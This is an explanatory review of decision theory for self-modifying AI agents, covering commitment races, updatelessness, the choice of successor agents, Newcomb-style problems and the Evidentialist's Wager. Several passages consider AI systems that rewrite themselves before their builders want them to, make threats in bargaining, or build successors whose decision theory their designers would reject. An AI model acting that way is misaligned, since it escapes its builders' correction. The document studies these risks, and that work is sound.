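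*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence could protect itself by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the method might keep a small overlap between two sets of demands from turning into a disaster, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the title.

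### Can an updateless agent take its time?

An updateless agent seems to have no reason to hurry, because next year it can still honour any commitment it should have made today. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this "costless commitment", since an FDT agent thinks an accurate predictor can see its decision process as clearly as a public promise. In the model, *c* would be zero for such an agent, so it could think for as long as it liked.

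This doesn't help an agent that isn't updateless yet. A CDT agent that puts off its rewrite until next year will produce a successor that ignores this year's predictions, so it loses something with every year of delay.

How long to wait also depends on how well other agents can predict the agent's behavior. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, commitment without an enforcement mechanism works better the better other agents are at predicting. A driver who is a poor judge of character may leave an honest FDT agent in the desert but rescue a CDT agent that can sign an enforceable contract. A predictor might also run only the first hundred steps of an agent's reasoning. If the agent needs a hundred and one steps to reach the right policy, the predictor won't see that policy, and the agent would have done better to commit to something simpler beforehand.

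Bargains create another reason to hurry. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future, so the parties need to make them before they have had time for serious reflection. For example, two groups might each have an even chance of ending up with all of some resource, and both might prefer a guaranteed half. Once they know who has won, the winner has no reason to share unless it signed an agreement or is updateless. An updateless group that waits could therefore share when it wins and get nothing when it loses, because its decision theory doesn't bind the other group.

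The most basic difficulty is working out what the agent *would* have committed itself to. The agent now knows things its earlier self didn't, and it has to decide which of them to leave out when it imagines that earlier self. If the imagined self knows that bullies are common and have already made their threats, it may decide to give in to them, and the agent gets no protection. If it knows too little, it may commit itself to something the agent now sees is stupid. Open-minded updatelessness is one attempt to avoid both problems.

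### Learning and bargaining power

Soto describes a trade-off between the value of information and strategic advantage for a digit of pi, but the same trade-off applies to any fact an agent might learn. An agent that lets its actions depend on a fact can respond better to that fact. But anyone who foresees the agent's response, and can affect what it learns, gains some control over the agent. The predictor in Chicken could beat Alice this way if she updated.

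Thinking about an opponent is a crude way of simulating it, and can have the same effect as watching it move. An agent that fears this may commit itself on the basis of its first vague impressions. Suppose that two drivers face the payoffs from Alice's game, in which giving way costs 1 and a crash costs 10. Each is 95 percent sure that the other will give way if it commits to daring, and expects to end up swerving if it waits. Committing is then worth

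0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.5,

while waiting is worth −1. Both commit, and both get −10. Neither made a mistake in its calculation, but both had an unfounded belief about other drivers and chose not to examine it.

Soto compares such agents to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. If you win 60 percent of the time at even odds, staking everything on each bet maximises your expected wealth but gives you only about a 0.6 percent chance of surviving ten bets. Agents that keep learning take smaller risks and may survive longer, but they may also lose most of what they have to bullies, so Soto isn't sure which kind would do better over time.

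A commenter replied that whenever an agent finds it would be better off not knowing something, it has found a flaw in its policy and should fix it. For example, if the agent learns that the other driver has committed to daring, it could dare often enough to make that driver regret the commitment. Soto answered that the only way to remove *every* such flaw is to be completely updateless, which makes everything depend on the agent's early beliefs. Being willing to risk a crash may also seem good only to an agent that expects opponents to respond sensibly.

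Another commenter doubted that updateless agents could race, because an agent that calculates its decision only discovers what it was always going to do, so neither agent really decides first. Soto accepted that there is already a fact about what each will do, but neither knows it while still thinking. An agent can still have a motive to stop thinking early if it believes that its own choice affects what the other is likely to do.

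A third reply is that anyone may rarely be able to make the predictions these commitments are meant to influence. An agent could let its choice depend on random numbers or obscure details of its past, so that simulating it would take a lot of computation. If most agents do this, they gain less by committing early. But an agent that wants others to trust its promises has to let them predict it.

Even very intelligent agents may not find a way around these difficulties. Soto points out that some problems get harder as the agents get smarter. Greater skill at Go makes it easier to beat a human, but not to beat an exact copy of yourself. Bargaining between superintelligences may be more like playing against the copy, because each side gets better at looking for an advantage as well as at cooperating. Even so, agents might learn that discoveries in some areas are usually safe, and keep an open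 mind about those while committing themselves on others.

### What the builders already know

Wyeth, who objected to binding an agent to its early mathematical beliefs, has a broader argument about agents that somebody else designs. When the builders of an AI switch it on, they know many things it doesn't, such as what kind of universe it is in. If the AI is updateless from that moment, and its prior covers a vast range of possible universes, it may make sacrifices for universes its builders already know don't exist.

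Suppose that an AI starts out thinking it equally likely that it is on Earth or on another planet. One policy would cost 100 units on Earth and bring in 101 on the other planet. By the AI's prior, this policy is worth

0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 100 = 0.5,

so the AI adopts it. The builders knew all along that the AI was on Earth, and to them the policy simply wastes 100 units. The AI will carry it out even after it has learned as much about Earth as they have.

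Wyeth thinks that an AI that commits before learning about the actual universe would probably fail, because rivals that learned first would overtake it. If it succeeded anyway, its prior would never come to match its designers' beliefs, so it would keep using resources on things they had no reason to want. Wyeth concludes that an AI should keep updating at least until it knows what its designers know.

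The opposing argument, from tiling, is that there is little point in building agents to update if they will want to stop as soon as they can. Wyeth accepts that a sufficiently powerful agent would make itself updateless about *future* decisions. But such an agent can keep everything it has already learned. Its wish to stop updating gives it no reason to forget facts such as which planet it is on, so it doesn't show that builders should give it a prior more ignorant than their own.

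The tiling argument is still a valid objection to Wyeth's proposal. Builders can't copy everything they know into an AI, so it has to learn much of it for itself. While it learns, it has a motive to rewrite itself, and it may do so long before it knows enough. If the builders make it updateless from the start, they can at least choose its prior carefully. An updateless AI can also find out where it is and act on that, unless its prior gives too much weight to possible worlds that reward acting differently.

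Wyeth suggests two ways to keep an AI from committing too soon. Its builders could prevent it from rewriting itself until it is roughly as intelligent as they are. The agent might then want to change its decision theory but be unable to, which Wyeth finds acceptable because no real agent fully controls what its later selves do. Alternatively, the builders could design it not to want such a change, either by giving it a prior that makes it cautious about self-modification or by having it trust only its designers to alter its code.

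Wyeth thinks people who want to adopt UDT should start from fairly recent beliefs, perhaps everything they currently know. Wyeth also thinks we are lucky that we couldn't rewrite ourselves as children, and that we have lost almost nothing by waiting, because real life contains essentially no Newcomb-like problems. If real life does lack such problems, *c* is close to zero for humans, and they can wait a long time before committing.

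### Small errors over many rewrites

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can rewrite itself without harm if it judges the future by its present goals and always chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect. It keeps the same basic model, in which each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, so the highest possible total utility is 1/(1 − *γ*).

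Their agent can adopt any policy it can name at any step. Its rewrites have no direct effect on the world or on its score, and nobody steps in to correct it. At the start, its choices are at most *ε* worse than the best available, measured by the total score it can expect. Tětek and colleagues prove that by step *t* the expected loss, counting only the scores from that step on, can be as large as

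min(*ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − *γ*)).

They also show that an agent can actually lose nearly this much, to within a factor of *γ*.

Suppose *ε* is 0.01 and *γ* is 0.9, so the highest total is again 10. The limit on the agent's loss is 0.07 at step 20, 0.6 at step 40 and 5 at step 60. By step 67 the limit has passed 10, so the agent may lose everything.

This can happen because the agent cares so little about the distant future. It might install a series of successors that do everything right for 66 steps and everything wrong afterwards. Measured from step 67, the loss is the full 10. Measured from the start, it is discounted to 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0095, which is within the agent's margin of error. If *γ* is 0.99, the same margin permits a total loss only from step 918. An agent that can't rewrite itself, and stays within the same margin at every step, never expects to lose more than 0.01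 from any step on.

If an agent has slightly mistaken beliefs or goals but chooses perfectly according to them, it sees no reason to replace them with worse ones, so self-modification doesn't add to the harm those mistakes cause.

| Error of 0.01 in | Greatest loss from any one step on, out of 10 | Can rewriting make it grow? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices | 0.01 at first, up to 10 by step 67 | Yes |
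| The score it gives each step | 0.2 | No |
| The probabilities it gives to what it will observe next | At most 1.65 | No |

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this. Their results suggest that an agent needs to be good at choosing successors, as well as right about the world, before it gives itself unlimited freedom to rewrite itself. Like the original theorem, these results don't cover rivals that respond to the agent's code. In a commitment race, a small mistake about what counts as bullying can start a war even if the agent chooses perfectly.

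### Commitments with a way out

An agent can also reduce the damage from an early error by leaving itself a way to correct it. In the waiting-time model, this lowers *L*. With *e* at 0.5 and *k* at 1 as before, the best delays are:

| Cost of an error | If a year's delay costs 5 | If a year's delay costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (permanent commitment) | 2.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 20 (mostly reversible) | 0.7 years | None |
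| 10 (almost fully reversible) | None | None |

However, other agents may give less in return for a commitment that its maker can revise. Suppose a provisional commitment limits the loss from an error to 20 but brings only four fifths of the benefits of a permanent one. The agent could commit provisionally now, keep thinking, and make the commitment permanent later.

If a year without any commitment means a loss of 5, each provisional year means a loss of 1. The best plan is then to make the commitment permanent after ln 50, or 3.9 years, for a total expected loss of about 10 + 3.9 + 1 = 14.9. Waiting 2.3 years without any commitment gives an expected loss of 16.5, so the provisional commitment helps only a little. If a year without a commitment means a loss of 25, the expected loss is 26.5 with a provisional commitment and 42.3 without one. A provisional commitment is therefore most useful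 to an agent that would lose the most by waiting without one.

One proposal would apply this idea to commitment races. All agents would register their commitments in a shared system, and each commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay. Before then, an agent could withdraw its commitment and would have to submit its final decision under seal. The agent that registered later could make its decision depend on the earlier agent's.

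In this system's example, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gets 10. Two drivers commit to daring within a second of each other, before either notices what the other is doing. Normally they would crash. Under the system, the later driver can seal the instruction "withdraw unless the other driver withdraws" and lose 20 instead of crashing. A further rule lets them use the delay to find a better deal, in which both stop and the later driver publicly admits defeat and pays the other 1. The earlier driver then gets 11 instead of 10, and the later one loses 1 instead of 20.

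The system works only if agents can't easily make binding commitments somewhere else. The later driver might also refuse to withdraw, hoping that the earlier one backs down. Agents that never meet, such as those who reason about each other across different universes, would have no shared system to register with.

Provisional commitments also bring back the danger that Tětek and colleagues describe, since every revision is another chance to choose a slightly worse successor. An agent could guard against this by accepting a revision only if it passes a test written at the beginning. But it would have to write that test while it still knew very little.

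## Which standard should judge a new decision theory

An agent normally evaluates a change to itself using its current decision theory. This works for a faster processor or a better memory, but it is awkward when the agent has just met an argument that its theory is wrong. Suppose Omega scanned a CDT agent at 6 p.m., and at 7 p.m. a friend explains to the agent why one-boxers end up rich. Under CDT, becoming a one-boxer would still cost the agent $1,000. A better argument would make no difference, because the calculation doesn't include the quality of the argument.

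An EDT agent is just as hard to persuade. If the friend argues for two-boxing and the predictor is perfect, becoming a two-boxer would be conclusive evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the EDT agent counts the change as a loss of $999,000. Each agent can understand the other's reasoning and still think it is an expensive mistake.

An agent that judges every change by CDT accepts only changes that CDT favours, so it ends up with Son of CDT. An agent that starts from EDT ends up with a different theory, whatever arguments they encounter. Yudkowsky has said that decision theory has several fixed points, and that self-improvement won't necessarily lead an AI to the one its builders wanted, just as it won't necessarily give the AI their values.

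In a recent LessWrong discussion, one participant concluded that a decision theory is probably more like a value than a belief about the world, so there is no reason to expect very intelligent agents to agree on one. Another thought this went too far and compared decision theories to Bayesian priors. Agents that start with different priors often come to agree as they see more evidence, but an agent that gives a hypothesis zero probability will never believe it. Decision theories might similarly fall into a few groups, with agents that start in the same group coming to agree.

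People don't usually choose their beliefs, so a CDT agent might also be convinced by an argument for one-boxing without first using CDT to decide whether to be. But it may foresee this. If it is sure that the argument would convert it, and that Omega has already scanned it, it should pay up to $1,000 not to hear the argument. If Omega has yet to scan it, and it has no other way to become a one-boxer, it should pay up to $999,000 to hear the argument.

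### Which theory does best?

One option is to judge each theory by its results instead of by its own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares defended functional decision theory (FDT) partly by asking which theory you would want a beloved daughter to follow. If followers of FDT get more of what they want, it would be strange for another theory to be correct.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, replies that the theory he would want the daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If long-dead predictors had filled boxes for her and he didn't know what was inside, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew what was inside and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT, since she would then take everything. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. The best procedure for a real person is probably a collection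 of rough rules, because nobody has time to calculate the expected value of every act.

Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. MacAskill thinks the argument from results conflates the two. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player does better to follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. The distinction supports the causal theorist's claim that it can be rational to become a one-boxer and still irrational to one-box. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it standard lore that being irrational can sometimes be beneficial.

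Even somebody who cares only about results has to say what the results would have been otherwise, and this is where the theories disagree. With a perfect predictor, the comparison in Newcomb's problem comes out like this:

| What the comparison holds fixed | Which choice does better |
|---|---|
| The contents of the opaque box | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |
| The accuracy of the predictor | One-boxing, by $999,000 |

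A causal theorist asked which act gets the most money will use the first row. MacAskill therefore says that pointing to FDT's success in the standard cases begs the question. Demski, replying in defence of FDT and UDT, agrees that what maximises utility is part of the dispute, and responds by stating the standard of comparison openly. By that standard, a theory does well if its policies have the highest expected value, calculated before the agent sees anything from the probabilities that define the problem.

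MacAskill objected that this standard would make you eat the wrong sandwich. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado to hummus, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. Avocado was the better choice by your earlier beliefs. Demski replied that a policy can depend on what you learn, and that even by your earlier beliefs, "eat whichever I turn out to like" was better than "eat avocado whatever happens".

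In Bomb, however, the earlier beliefs still favour taking Left. Demski compares anyone who complains about this to a gambler who accepted a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. The comparison is not quite fair to the critics, because the person looking at the bomb hasn't yet taken a box, whereas the gambler has already placed the bet.

### Decision theory as a drug trial

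Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) gives the strongest defence of judging decision theories by their results. Greene treats a decision problem as a thought experiment that works like a drug trial, in which the researcher varies one thing and controls for everything it can't affect.

If the trial varies *acts*, it must hold the contents of the boxes fixed, and two-boxing wins. If it varies *theories*, it starts when an agent can first adopt a theory. If the prediction is made after that, agents with a one-boxing theory tend to get the million. Both trials measure ordinary cause and effect, so on Greene's view you can be a one-boxer without giving up causal reasoning.

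Greene prefers to compare agents that follow different decision theories. Bad luck, false beliefs and weak abilities can all keep an agent from its goals, but it seems odd to add rationality to this list. If agents were otherwise alike, we might expect the most rational ones to do best.

In a fair trial, the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited computing power. The rewards must meet something like Demski's fairness condition, so they can't depend on which theory an agent holds.

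Greene's trial doesn't simply favour EDT either. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, followers of EDT take both and tend to end up poor, just like followers of CDT. Another problem case is a smoker who believes that smoking is harmless and that a lesion causes both cancer and the habit of smoking. On a simple reading of EDT, a follower would refrain, because refraining is evidence of not having the lesion. But neither the act nor the theory can affect the lesion, so the smokers do better in the trial.

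Greene also uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling to show that results can reveal a rule that first principles miss. Two people in separate rooms win a prize if they both name the same side of a coin. Heads and tails are equivalent in standard game theory, so players who follow it choose at random and win half the time. In practice, a large majority say heads. If nine in ten do, two strangers will win 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. A theory of rational choice that can't recommend heads seems incomplete.

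This is a good reason to take results seriously, but the CDT agent's reasoning is still circular. Greene says that if a predictor acted before the agent was born, a trial would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own decision theory. A similar problem arises at 7 p.m. if Omega scanned the agent at 6. A trial that starts when the agent can first replace its theory is too late to affect the scan, so the two-boxers finish $1,000 ahead. A trial that starts when somebody first gave the agent a theory favours the one-boxers. The agent has to choose a starting time before it can run either trial, much as an updateless agent has to choose a time 0.

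### When causal decision theorists end up richer

Wei Dai raised another difficulty in a 2023 list of open problems. Suppose 90 percent of a population follow UDT and 10 percent follow CDT, and nobody can tell them apart. They meet in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

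Each UDT agent reasons that all the others will choose as it does. If they all cooperate, each expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and if they all defect, each gets 1. They therefore cooperate, while the CDT agents defect. The results are:

- UDT agents: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- CDT agents: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

In this population the CDT agents are richer, so they can now use the "why aren't you rich?" argument against the others, and they don't want to switch theories. One commenter didn't think this was a serious problem for UDT, because it is always profitable when others think their choices are tied to yours and you know they aren't. That seems to explain the result, but someone who chooses a decision theory by comparing wealth in this population will still choose CDT.

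Dai's list of problems also covered selfish values, bargaining and how humans can reason about an algorithm they can't inspect. Because of these problems, he was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track, and he thought the work on it would have interested more philosophers if its supporters had presented it as showing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. Another researcher replied that later work had made progress on several of the problems and supported the intuitions behind UDT. Dai remained sceptical because, in his experience, new problems tend to appear just when a philosophical solution looks close.

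### Can the agent test its own counterfactuals?

Another suggestion is to use self-modification to decide which comparison is right. Demski (2015), in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, argues that the correct way for an agent to imagine having chosen differently is the way it would adopt if it did not already use it.

In Demski's example, Omega will offer Sandy favourable bets on remote digits of pi only if it predicts that she would pay after losing. Sandy is updateless about coins but not about mathematics, so she would refuse to pay, and Omega never offers her a bet. She therefore has a reason to become logically updateless as well.

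Demski notices that Omega must already have some method of imagining alternatives in order to decide what Sandy would do if she lost. An Omega with a different method might reward Sandy for adopting that one instead, so the example alone shows only that Sandy should reason in whatever way her betting partner rewards. Demski hoped that a more general argument could solve this problem.

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that appeals to success generally leave this sort of gap. If winning means never choosing a plan that is certain to be worse than another, many incompatible beliefs and methods qualify. If it means following methods that have worked before, an agent needs a reason to think that whatever made them work will carry over to the new case. A method that does well after many attempts may also be no help when the first mistake is irreversible. They conclude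 that agents also need principles they accept for other reasons, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Results can't prove these principles, but people can still reflect on which ones they find compelling, as they do in ethics.

### An agent that isn't sure

An agent that hears a good argument against its theory may just become less confident in it. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) asks how someone unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct should make decisions.

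In one version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes contain doses of a cure for a fatal disease. The transparent box holds one dose, and the opaque box holds ten or none. Suppose the predictor is 99 percent reliable. According to EDT, one-boxing saves 9.9 lives on average and two-boxing saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives. According to CDT, two-boxing always saves one more life than one-boxing.

Before you choose, somebody offers to sell you a book from the year 10,000 for $5. It contains the correct decision theory, with arguments that will convince anyone who reads them. You will forget it all after choosing, so the book has no other use. Neither EDT nor CDT recommends buying it, because you could keep the $5 and immediately make the choice the theory already favors, which is one-boxing for EDT and two-boxing for CDT. Yet refusing to pay $5 for the book would seem reckless.

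You can calculate the book's value by giving each theory a probability. Suppose you have 10 percent credence in EDT. Without the book, two-boxing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 8.8 = 0.88 lives, and one-boxing has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 lives. The book would save the 0.88 lives that even the better choice loses in expectation. MacAskill and colleagues take cases like this to show that in some sense you ought to take your uncertainty into account.

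They also argue that people's intuitions depend on what is at stake. Suppose the opaque box may hold a million life-saving doses and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Almost anyone would leave the gum, even if they thought CDT was probably right. In a second case, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds a million doses and the gum if the predictor expected you to take it alone. Here it seems better to take both, because one-boxing gains only the gum according to EDT and gives up a million lives according to CDT. EDT recommends one-boxing in both cases and CDT recommends two-boxing in both, so neither theory alone explains why people would switch. In an experiment by MacAskill and others, people were also more likely to one-box when more was at stake under EDT.

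This suggests a rule for hedging. Let *p* be your credence in EDT, and let the stakes under each theory be the difference it sees between the two options. If you are otherwise certain of CDT, you should choose the act that EDT favours when

*p* × (stakes under EDT) > (1 − *p*) × (stakes under CDT).

If *p* is 0.01 and the stakes are 1,000 to 1, the left side is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the right side is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. You should therefore do what EDT recommends, even though you are 99 percent sure EDT is wrong. You would switch to CDT's choice only if your credence in EDT fell below about 0.1 percent.

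The original Newcomb's problem has almost exactly these stakes if the predictor is perfect. A CDT agent that came to have 1 percent credence in EDT, and hedged between the two theories, would take one box even if Omega had scanned it long ago. It would also build its successor without the exception for old predictions. So an argument may change what an agent builds without convincing the agent.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

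MacAskill and colleagues use this rule to argue that altruists should nearly always act as EDT recommends. If the universe contains many people who think like you, your one-boxing is evidence that they will one-box too. This raises the stakes under EDT, because an altruist also cares about the lives those people save, but not under CDT, because you don't cause their choices.

If you are alone with the cures and have 1 percent credence in EDT, the stakes weighted by credence are 0.088 for one-boxing and 0.99 for two-boxing, so you should take both boxes. EDT's stakes would have to be 11.25 times as high to reverse this. If your one-boxing raises the probability that each similar person will one-box by only one percentage point, each of them adds 0.088 lives to EDT's stakes, and 1,025 such people are enough to make one-boxing the better choice. MacAskill and colleagues consider this number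 small, since by one of Bostrom's estimates the Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives.

The same argument applies to someone unsure whether to accept CDT or FDT, which also takes account of other people's similar choices. It doesn't apply to egoists, who don't care what happens to similar people elsewhere.

Some people may tend to do the opposite of what you do, one-boxing when you two-box. If they greatly outnumbered the people who resemble you, EDT would recommend that an altruist take both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues think you would need a special reason to expect this, and that in any case EDT would still determine what you do.

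The argument also requires a way to compare the stakes under the two theories. Such comparisons have proved hard for moral theories, but MacAskill and colleagues think they are easier here because a decision theory doesn't specify what to value. CDT and EDT can both assign the same value to a life, and they differ only in which probabilities they use.

A critic may object that this common scale favours EDT from the start, much as equating average and total utilitarianism in a one-person world favours total utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which the scale favours CDT. You are raising money for charity and must decide whether to take a sure $10,000 in addition to an opaque box that may hold $20,000. Your evil twin, who will do whatever you do, faces the same choice with half the money and gives it to a cause that exactly cancels yours.

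- Stakes under CDT: $10,000
- Stakes under EDT without the twin: 0.99 × $20,000 − (0.01 × $30,000 + 0.99 × $10,000) = $9,600
- Stakes under EDT with the twin: half of this, or $4,800

The case shows that the scale doesn't guarantee a win for EDT. But MacAskill and colleagues also argue that such cases are rare, so EDT will still win nearly every time. A causal theorist could accept that lives have equal value under both theories and still doubt that this measures how bad it is to ignore good news about lives you can't affect.

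Tiny credences are a more serious worry. Even a one-in-a-billion credence in EDT determines your choice once the stakes are more than about a billion to one, as they can be in a large enough universe. MacAskill and colleagues also consider an infinite universe, using a principle that compares options over larger and larger regions around you. In that case, any credence in EDT above zero is enough. By the same reasoning, an even less plausible theory could overrule EDT if the stakes were higher still under that theory.

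An agent should not give EDT zero credence just because it gives a terrible answer to some problem, such as that the trading program should pay the researcher who writes about the scandal. Critics who can choose any problem can find a terrible answer from every theory, so by that standard every theory would get zero credence. An agent with zero credence in a theory also could not learn that the theory was right.

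A rule for hedging is itself a kind of decision theory, so an agent can be unsure about it too. It might think it should instead follow the most probable theory. It would need a third rule to choose between these two, and a fourth if it doubted the third. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume it can be solved. The regress also affects the agent that consults only CDT. Under CDT, hedging against an old prediction costs $1,000, so the agent will refuse to hedge unless its choices already respond to its doubts.

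### Can anyone check the answer?

Dai would like an AI to settle such questions by doing good philosophy, not by applying the decision theory it already has. He has suggested that it would be dangerous to spend superhuman amounts of computation on anything except philosophy until philosophy recommends something else. He worries that the AI might do philosophy badly. It might avoid an obvious mistake like CDT but make a subtler one, such as simulating a rival for so long that the rival gains by making demands.

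In 2012, Yudkowsky was sceptical of having an AI answer philosophical questions that its makers couldn't. He argued that such questions are hard because we don't know which procedure would give the right answer, not because the procedure takes too much computing. If we knew the procedure, we could probably work out the answer ourselves. Dai has argued the opposite.

DiGiovanni doubts that better reasoning would settle everything, because some standards determine what counts as a mistake, and there may be no objective way to verify them. He illustrates this with two copies of AlignedBot, an AI that shares its makers' values and is as capable as possible wherever objective feedback exists.

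The copies are deciding whether to cooperate with superintelligences in other universes. The first estimates a 0.213 probability that a distant superintelligence reasons as it does. The second asks why it accepts the principles behind this estimate. The first says they work, since they have produced accurate forecasts in many settings. The second objects that these same principles define what counts as "working".

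The agents consider asking more copies of themselves, then realise that the humans did the same by handing over the problem. They turn to their developers' old records and plan to follow an idealised version of the developers' views, but then have to ask what "idealised" means.

DiGiovanni thinks people should consider some of these questions in advance, because the first AIs to take over the work will start from attitudes that shape their successors' conclusions. An AI could be excellent at everything its makers can test and still start with attitudes they would reject on reflection. Giving the work to many copies of careful humans might help, but somebody would still have to decide which humans were careful.

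Paul Christiano is less worried about which decision theory an agent starts with. He told Garrabrant that anyone who trusts an agent's decisions should also trust its choice of successor. He accepts that a poor decision theory would do some harm, but considers other problems in AI safety much more urgent. He also thinks there is a reasonable chance that a better understanding of AIs built for limited tasks will make the decision theory problems obsolete.

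Christiano's reply is convincing if we trust X because we accept its decision theory. A committed causal theorist has no reason to complain about the successor that a competent CDT agent writes. But people often trust an agent because of its record, and most of that record will come from situations where CDT, EDT and UDT recommend the same action. A CDT agent could run a hospital perfectly for years without showing how it would respond to a prediction already made about it. Its choice of successor is one of the few decisions where the difference between these theories matters.

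A participant in the recent LessWrong discussion suggested that the agent's builders could try to make it avoid acts that depend on a decision theory humans might reject on reflection, and have it help humans work out which theory they accept. The participant had no opinion on whether this approach would work better for decision theories than it does for values. It would keep the agent from using its first theory to settle which theory is right, but the agent would have to wait for humans to finish thinking, while its rivals might already be making commitments.
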